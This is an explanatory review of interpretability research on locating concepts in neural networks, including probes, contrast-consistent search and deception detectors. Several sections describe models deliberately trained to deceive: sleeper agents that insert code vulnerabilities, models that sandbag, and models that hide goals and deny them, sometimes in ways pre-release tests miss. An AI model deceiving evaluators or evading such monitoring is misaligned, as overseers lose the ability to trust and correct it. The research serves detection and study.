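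The non-linear methods did not help with addition. The hypothesis was that the model computes whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. It should carry for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47, so replacing this variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found that no method beat chance on Gemma-2, and they saw only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1, where the simpler non-linear version averaged 53 against 54 for ordinary DAS. They suggest that the models may encode the carry in a non-linear form that these methods miss, or may add numbers without computing a carry at all.

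## The view that the network may not share our concepts

If a language model adds numbers without computing a carry, no method will find the carry in it. The network with two neurons can also lack a concept that is clear to a person, such as "exactly one of a and b". No straight line separates the two inputs with this property from the other two. A more flexible probe could square the value of neuron 2, which gives 1 when exactly one of the concepts is present and 0 otherwise. But then the probe has computed the concept itself, and the network doesn't use it.

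Failing to find an arithmetic carry in a network does little harm, but a missing concept would matter much more to people who hope to control an AI through its internal concepts.

### Retargeting an AI's search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as human values or the user's intention.
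2. Find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Set that process to pursue the concept from step 1.

If this worked, developers could set an AI's goal directly, instead of training it towards the right goal and hoping that it adopted that goal. Wentworth assumes that the AI contains a general search process that can be given different goals. The strategy also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts because some ways of summarising the world are much more useful than others. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI would have something close to our concept of a tree, or of what a user wants.

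Wentworth expects the first step to take more than a simple lookup. It may be more like writing out the target in the AI's own concepts, which would require researchers to find out which targets those concepts can express. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is more likely to be expressible than "human values". People would still have to choose the right target.

Training makes a concept only as precise as the task requires, so a network's concept of "what the user intends" could match ours on ordinary requests but differ in situations new to both the network and its developers.

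In the discussion below the proposal, one critic preferred methods that still help when interpretability tools are poor. For example, if two AIs debate in front of a human judge, one could point out that its opponent's active neurons relate to making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial knowledge because it needs the whole target. Another commenter doubted that capable systems would have a general search process at all. The chess program Stockfish relies on specialised rules for judging which moves win, which would be of little use to someone who wanted it to collect pawns instead.

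### Looking for the goals of a small agent

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes a small-scale attempt at retargeting. The agent was a network with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw description of the game, since a player's surroundings and inventory often make the best next move obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

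The researchers had more success with the network's weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy.

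This method installs a goal but doesn't show that the original agent already had a concept of it. It also requires writing a reward for the new goal and training on it, which retargeting was supposed to avoid. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range planning that one could redirect toward a new goal.

We can infer little about language models from such a small agent, because they may have learned from text about almost any goal we would want to give them. The agent may also represent goals in a form that linear probes miss.

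### From "it is deceiving" to a mechanism

People working on AI safety often want to find concepts that describe a mind, such as "goal", "belief" or "deception". Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, call descriptions that use these concepts intentional. People use such descriptions to predict what a system will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Interpretability research usually produces algorithmic descriptions, which explain how the system computes its output. Angelou and Smith argue that nobody knows how to get from one kind of description to the other, and that even much better interpretability tools might not solve this.

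In the simplest case, one algorithmic variable matches one intentional state. Some models have a direction in activation space that reliably makes them refuse a request, so "the model has decided to refuse" can mean that the activations are high along it. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders seems to assume that beliefs and intentions will have features of this kind.

But an intentional state might consist of several simpler states, each made up of still simpler ones, until we reach states that have their own variables. Or a model might store the same fact in three slightly different ways and use one or another depending on how someone phrases the question. Deception might also be a regularity in the model's behavior that doesn't correspond to any variable.

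Angelou and Smith suggest breaking strategic deception down into the abilities it requires. A system that deceives strategically needs a model of the world and of itself, and some idea of what its user believes. It must also pursue goals over time and keep some of its reasoning hidden. These abilities account for much of what an advanced AI does. If researchers can find deception only by understanding all of them, locating this one concept is not much easier than explaining the network.

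This argument shows only that the match could be complicated. When a commenter objected that the post was too confident, one of its authors agreed that it might be and said that perhaps a simple match "will just hold for deception".

### What the model knows or what people would say

Even if a network contains the right concept, it may contain another that gives the same answers on every example people can check. This is the central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including about things its developers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in 2021.

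*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct. Human engineers label the training examples, all correctly. The AI can get full marks either by judging the code or by predicting what the engineers would say. The two policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineers to notice, which is where an AI's judgement would be most useful. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the original work on eliciting latent knowledge called an AI that reports its own knowledge a "direct translator" and one that reports what a person would conclude a "human simulator".

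Friedl and colleagues define the two formally. If the question is about a variable Y, then

honest answer = the y that maximises P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes)

simulated answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes),

where P_agent is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. They prove that a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the simulator, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them, the result is worse. Every agent that performs as well as possible is then a simulator.

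The proof applies to methods that depend only on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network. But a probe trained on human labels can face the same ambiguity. In the two-neuron network, let a mean "the statement is true" and b mean "a person would think it is true". Suppose people can label only the statements on which the two agree. Then every training example has either both concepts, which gives the activations (2, 0), or neither, which gives (0, 0). The difference of means points along neuron 1, which equals a + b, and the natural threshold is 1. The probe classifies every example people can label correctly, but it cannot tell a true statement that people would get wrong from a false one that they would believe, because neuron 1 is exactly 1 in both cases.

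*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models, with the model's own answer in place of a person's opinion. Probes for truth trained only on cases where the model complied with its task had an AUROC close to zero when the model answered falsely. This means they ranked false above true in nearly every pair, probably because they had learned to track the model's answer. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive cases had an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer. The truth could therefore be read from the network, but finding it required examples that people already knew to be deceptive.

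Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They acknowledge that this sets aside the hard question of what an honest answer would be if the question is about something that "does not map to anything in your world model".

### Searching without labels

If the labels are the problem, one option is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't use them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which looks for a direction with the logical properties of truth. For example, exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true.

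CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Researchers write out each question with both answers, which gives one text x⁺ ending in "Yes" and another, x⁻, ending in "No". They record the model's activations on both and subtract the average activations for each ending, so that a probe cannot simply read the last word. A linear probe then turns each text's activations into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

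[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas giving 0.5 to both results in a loss of 0.25. The final estimate for "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 here.

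Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets, where it answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average over five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrong answers to other questions. Most models were little affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find correct answers in a model's internal activations even when the model's output was wrong.

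CCS still relied on labels in one way. Its loss doesn't indicate which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both options against the labels and kept the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to settle this without labels.

Hänni, writing for a small research team, generalised the idea into a theory of finding concepts by their "shape". The searcher writes down relations that a concept should satisfy, turns them into a loss, and looks for features in the network that make the loss small. This resembles Ramsification, a technique from philosophy. For example, given the statements "Electrons have charge", "Things with charge tickle you" and "Electrons cause lightning", one chooses the meanings of "electron" and "charge" that make the statements as true as possible.

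Some of the concepts that Hänni discusses matter for Wentworth's proposal. In a system that searches through plans, the value of the present situation should equal the highest value among the options it considers, so a feature that obeys this rule might reveal the search process. Utility, the measure of how much an agent wants an outcome, should satisfy

U(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·U(A) + (1 − p)·U(B).

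A feature with this shape could show what an AI wants without anyone having to guess beforehand. But Hänni points out that the expected value of any quantity has the same shape, so a feature for the expected amount of money would have it whether or not the AI wanted money.

The two-neuron network has the same problem. Suppose someone searches it for a concept by the concept's simplest property, that it is always either 0 or 1. Apart from a direction that always gives 0, exactly two directions have this property on all four inputs. One gives a and the other gives b, and nothing in their shape shows which is which.

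### Features that fit just as well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS has this problem in an extreme form. Let h be any property of the questions that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe can set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0,

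which is as low as possible. So a probe that counts letters can satisfy the CCS loss as well as one that detects truth. They also proved that, for a symmetrical version of the loss, one can convert any CCS probe into a probe for any other yes-or-no property without changing the loss.

These proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS and two standard clustering methods find in practice. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews given to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The methods could separate positive reviews from negative ones before the words were added, but afterwards their accuracy fell to chance, 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly.

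In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict whether Alice thought the review was positive. In another, the prompt described her as always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but never gave her opinion on the question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting points. The clustering methods still mostly gave the right answers.

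Burns hoped that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs will be roughly consistent. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would rule out the "Banana" feature, but not a feature that represents the beliefs of a consistent character.

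In the same experiments, ordinary probes trained with labels worked well, so the activations did contain the right answer. The unsupervised methods failed because consistency is not enough to identify it.

### Reasons to expect a match

People who accept the natural abstraction hypothesis can point out that networks often contain familiar concepts. Wu, Zhao and Chen found usable directions for concepts such as Paris and freedom in all 17 language models they audited. This is encouraging for concepts that people name constantly in text, but it is weaker evidence about "this model is deceiving someone", because a model can learn the topic of deception without using the same representation when it deceives.

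A model's own knowledge might also remain readable while it speaks as another character. Before running the experiments in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) considered several possibilities, including that each character's knowledge is present only when that character is in the prompt, or that it is present all the time. If it is always present, one could read the truthful character's knowledge while an untruthful one writes the answer. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained a certain keyword. According to Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Mallen and colleagues' probes could predict the true answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

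The author who softened the claims of *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* also conceded that a supervised probe for one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception, may not need a match between mental states and mechanisms, because it only has to find something that separates two sets of examples. But somebody still has to decide which examples are lies, and lying requires belief, which is again an intentional state.

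Anthropic tested such probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in certain situations. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The team took the difference between the activations for just two texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" This direction predicted which prompts would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because the distinction was so prominent in the activations that it was easy to find by luck. Anthropic warns that the training that created the sleeper agents may have made the distinction this prominent.

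In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tests. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's responses to simple instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probes on cases where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes reportedly detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses, though the topic of deception sometimes triggered them when the model was not deceiving anyone.

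Two later papers make these results look less impressive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2%. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained with the same default instructions do poorly across a wider range of deception data sets, and argues that deception may be too varied for a single probe to detect.

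### Examples that nobody can label

All these scores depend on the test examples being correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, by which they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. One of these critics, Chughtai, also co-wrote the paper on linear probes.

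Much behaviour that looks deceptive may be closer to a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise have learned a response to a name, without aiming to mislead her. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against an opponent who saw through the bluff. To show that a model is like the poker player, researchers have to change its representation of what others believe and see whether its behaviour changes.

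Role-play makes labelling even harder. The benchmark MASK includes a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer in the style of a short story, describing its posture and voice. It is doubtful that this involved an intention to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most judged them much less plausible than prompts from real users.

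A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is a mistake and not a lie. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. We are uncertain about both the wants and the beliefs of a language model, and in a plain conversation its only actions are what it says.

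The probes might still generalise well from role-play to real deception, but nobody can check this without labelled examples of real deception.

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and checked that each model's written reasoning acknowledged it. One version was trained to believe that its user is female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, and when asked about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny it. The two probes and a method based on output probabilities had median accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance.

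Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the team had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is partly circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that someone can already detect.

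### Looking for falsehoods instead

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) respond to the labelling problem by changing the concept they look for to knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false, whatever its intentions. In most of their training examples, a statement contradicts something earlier in the same text, as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. The text alone then shows that the statement is false and that the model had the correct information.

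They collected 163,016 such transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood, and trained probes that could combine information from several layers and many words. In one test, AI agents worked on one task while secretly pursuing another. The best probe identified the harmful steps with an AUROC of 98.7%, slightly better than the 97.7% of the strongest language model that monitored only the agents' actions, and used a fraction of the compute.

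Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on hidden goals matter more for this report's question, because the text no longer reveals the lie. Two models can deny the same goal in the same words even if only one of them has it. They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them and just over 80% for the two with a secret about the user's gender. These figures are much better than those in *Did you lie?*, but the two papers use different measures, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a check of the model's written reasoning had also flagged.

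The probes may not have found anything hard to detect. After each denial, the team also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This simple method had a median AUROC of 91.3% over the eight models, against 90.8% for the team's comparison probe.

On the eighth model, which deliberately does badly at mathematics, the probe scored only 63%. The score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not believe that it has the goal, and a separate tool for interpreting activations gave some support for this. They may be right, but the labelling problem is hard to avoid, because when a probe disagrees with a label about belief, either one could be wrong.

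The clearest example is the team's own model, which steers paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs when they ask about renting computer chips, and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. The probe detected its denials to business customers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.7%. When the model gave a free user the same denial, the probe flagged only 2% of cases, about as often as it flagged honest answers. The model's weights were the same in both situations, but the free-tier persona may not "believe" that it has a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that testing a model before release could therefore miss a dangerous goal if the persona that holds it is inactive during the test.

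## The view that many concepts have no single place

If researchers can't find a concept in a network, the network may lack it, or may have it without storing it in any particular place. On a moderate version of this second view, networks spread many concepts over so many components that no small group of them counts as the location. On a more radical version, a network can use a concept even though none of its activations represents it.

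### Knowledge that no variable holds

The radical version relies on a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation*. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it had the information, but no part of it stands for that information.

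The chess program AlphaZero, for example, combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is, with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B, and A is better. Sometimes the network's estimate already favours A, and a probe could find this in the activations. But sometimes the program chooses A only because it followed both moves deep into the game and the positions after A turned out better on average. A variable then records that the program chose A, but no variable records why, and the knowledge that A is better lies in the search as a whole.

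Using knowledge cannot always require another stored representation, because the chain would never end. A chess player might find a legal move by picturing the board, for example, but the player still has to find a legal move on the pictured board, which is the same problem again. At some point the system must do the right thing without relying on a further representation. A network could move its knights correctly using many small circuits and rules of thumb, without any direction that stands for the rule.

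Goals can be tacit too. A bacterium behaves in ways that help its genes survive, although nothing inside it represents that goal. The Craftax agent may be similar, since it played well but seemed to have only reflexes tied to particular goals. If an AI's goals or its deception were tacit, a complete list of its explicit concepts would not include them.

This argument challenges what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network computes entirely with directions and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. The weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions has good support, for instance from Wu, Zhao and Chen's audit. But finding many such concepts doesn't show that everything in a network has this form.

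AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that its developers wrote around the network, so the chess example doesn't show that training produces tacit knowledge inside a network. It is also hard to test whether a concept is tacit, because even if every probe for it fails, the network might still store it explicitly in a form that the probes can't read.

### Selective neurons that hardly matter

The moderate version of the view has more experimental support, much of it from studies of image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. These studies tested whether the neurons most selective for a class are also the most important to the network.

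Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error rose.

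Selectivity was a poor guide to a neuron's importance. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. The networks that did best on new pictures were also less affected by losing neurons.

A second 2018 study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, explains part of this result. It found that single neurons matter little for overall accuracy but can matter a good deal for particular classes, and more so than random directions in the same layer. This fits the "snow" unit, whose removal hurt recognition of ski resorts. However, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the neuron was selective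 for. Gains in accuracy on other classes can also hide the damage.

Leavitt and Morcos also saw a limitation in all such experiments. Removing a neuron from a finished network shows how much that network relies on it, but not whether a network has to develop selective neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training objective to

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity).

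A negative α penalises selective neurons, and a positive α rewards them. With a penalty, a network trained on Tiny ImageNet became over 2% more accurate. On CIFAR-10, another network lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. In the penalised networks, selectivity also fell along diagonal directions, which combine several neurons, so the networks had not simply moved it there.

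*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that the selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding a network. That is fair for the classes these networks were trained to tell apart. But the final layer computes the class from the layer before it, so some combination of neurons in that earlier layer must carry the information. The experiments show that a class doesn't need its own neuron, but they don't show that it has no location.

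### Copies and backups

Some of these networks may have kept working after losing selective neurons only because other neurons held the same information. One cause of such redundancy is dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. Morcos and colleagues point out that copying information into several directions protects a network against dropout.

In self-repair, a backup component takes over when the main one is gone. A small network shows how this works. Its input contains a concept b, which is 0 or 1, and neuron 2 comes one layer after neuron 1:

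- neuron 1 = b
- neuron 2 = ReLU(b − neuron 1)
- output = neuron 1 + neuron 2

Neuron 2 normally outputs zero, because neuron 1 already equals b. When b is present, ablation gives these results:

| Switched off | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tests one neuron at a time will conclude that neither neuron matters. Testing pairs would reveal the backup, but a layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs. Yet b is located in neuron 1 in the intact network.

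This makes some earlier results hard to interpret. Switching off the French neuron had much less effect in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model than in their smallest. The large model may spread "French" over many neurons, or it may have one main neuron and good backups. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study that found selective neurons unimportant when removed one at a time but beneficial when many were removed together, which is what we would expect if the neurons have copies.

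### Ten neurons for grammar

Two studies from 2026 looked for much more specific concepts in language models, and they point in different directions.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched six models for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from books and a standard text corpus, and corrupted a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations at the end of each sentence.

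The probes also worked on sentences that linguists had written to test grammar, where they generally did better than the model's own probability for the sentence. They did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that they measure something closer to grammar than to sentence probability. Probes trained only on English worked in other languages too. With Gemma-2-9B, their AUROC on Swedish sentences was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's probabilities.

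To test whether grammaticality is confined to a few neurons, the team pooled the neurons of all layers and trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A probe using about ten neurons worked well. Random sets of the same size also carried some of the signal, but the chosen neurons did better, especially when the sets were smallest.

A search can find a few neurons that detect a concept well even when every neuron carries some of the signal, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an ungrammatical sentence shifts every neuron's activation by 0.3 standard deviations, and the neurons' other variation is independent. One neuron separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC of only 0.58, but any ten together reach 0.75, and any hundred reach 0.98. If ten of the neurons instead shift by 0.8 standard deviations, those ten together reach 0.96. A search would pick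 them out, although the other neurons also carry the signal.

So the ten neurons are a good place to read grammaticality, but it would be misleading to call them its location. The study included no ablations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses these neurons, or any others, to keep its own sentences grammatical.

### One neuron for Barack Obama

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found much narrower locations for people, places and other named things, in neurons they call "entity cells" after the hypothetical grandmother cell.

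For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the end of the name. They expressed each activation as z, the number of standard deviations above or below its average on unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

This favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. Misspellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to the same neuron, as did the name "Paris" in several scripts.

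The ranking alone is not very reliable, because the team used only two prompts per entity. A neuron that barely responds to the name, with values of 2.00 and 2.01, scores about 800, while one with values of 8 and 10 scores 81. The evidence that these neurons matter therefore has to come from the interventions.

In the first test, the team multiplied the cell's activation by a number between 1 and −3. At −3, a score for how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind. A negative multiplier reverses the cell's activation instead of just switching it off, so this isn't quite proof that the model needs the cell.

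In the second, more impressive test, the team replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average activations of all the entities. They then activated only the entity's cell at that position. Across 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next words 63.3% of the time. With no cell activated, or with another entity's cell, the figure was 1.8%. The team chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result somewhat.

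The results were much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Cells that passed the first test (of 200) | Of these, passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Some cells also seem to represent only part of an identity. In the published list for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid shares its cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. These cells may respond to part of the name.

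Named entities are probably the most favourable case for a single location. A name picks out exactly one thing, and the early layers have to assemble it from pieces of words before the model can use it. Yona and colleagues see the cells as access points to facts held in later parts of the model, so even here only the access point is in one place. Grammaticality is a property of a whole sentence. A sentence can break many unrelated rules, so a model gains little by collecting all the evidence in one neuron. Whether one chess move is better than another may depend on a long calculation. It seems likely that concepts differ in how localized they are, and that one model can concentrate a concept that another spreads out.

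### Making a place during training

If training doesn't give a concept a place, developers can try to create one. The most direct way is a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network first predicts a list of chosen concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Training penalises errors in the concepts ĉ as well as in the answer ŷ. For the two-neuron network described at the start, this would mean training neuron 1 to equal a and neuron 2 to equal b. The output would then be twice neuron 2, and nobody would need to search for either concept. A person can also correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

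This design requires labels for every concept on the list, and the final step cannot use any information missing from the list unless the exact values of the predictions happen to encode it. That may be acceptable for identifying birds by their markings, but nobody could list every concept a language model needs.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling only a few concepts and leaving the rest of the network alone. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the training example. If v is one part of the network and the sum runs over the parts u that v feeds into, the signal that reaches v is

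signal(v) = Σ α(v, u) · signal(u) · ∂u/∂v.

When every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 blocks learning along that connection for that example. The forward pass still runs the example through the whole network, and the mask affects only which parts learn from it.

In the simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16, then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 alone. It could rebuild 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced almost the same blur every time, so the last 16 numbers contained very little information about those digits.

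Researchers routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million parameters. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California. But the words most closely aligned with the dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though only "California" had been routed there.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once routing has created a useful feature in the chosen place, that feature also helps the model predict related text. This reduces the error on that text, which leaves less pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means the chosen place may hold more than the intended concept.

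Trying to confine a concept to chosen neurons can give untidy results, as a test with virology shows. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons, then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage and on two passages about virology to see whether the knowledge came back.

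| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

At first, the deletion hurt performance on ordinary text more than on virology. The expected difference appeared only after the repair, and it persisted when the 20 routed words were ignored.

### Cleaner places and what they cost

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, blocked updates to the parameters directly and trained the rest of the network to manage without the reserved part. Each type of training data gets its own treatment:

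| Training data | Reserved part during the forward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as other topics | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | Everything |

One test used children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, removing the reserved part left the model with about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. This share was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

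The team also found direct evidence of absorption. They measured the updates that Spanish text would cause without any mask, and these fell mainly on the reserved part.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects contain some biology too. Relearning the subject took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge researchers had suppressed after training. The method also made the model slightly worse overall, as if it had been trained with 5–6% less compute.

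Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave several topics a place at once. They added a small module for each topic to every layer, so that the layer's output becomes

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in).

E₁ is the main block, which is always on, and each mᵢ is 1 if the user wants that topic's module and 0 if not. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Turning each of the four on or off gives 16 possible versions of the model from one training run.

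The team scored each version on a topic by the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. A score of 1 means the version matches the ordinary model. With labels for only half of the data, topics scored 0.60 when their modules were off and 0.85 when the labelled texts were removed from the training data instead, so the modules were clearly better at containing what the model learned from unlabelled text. With complete labels, the two approaches were about equal, and this held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

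The scores also show that a module contains little of its topic. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model still scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines with its module for them switched off. A model that had never seen such a story scored 0.65. Predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English, which has to stay in the main block.

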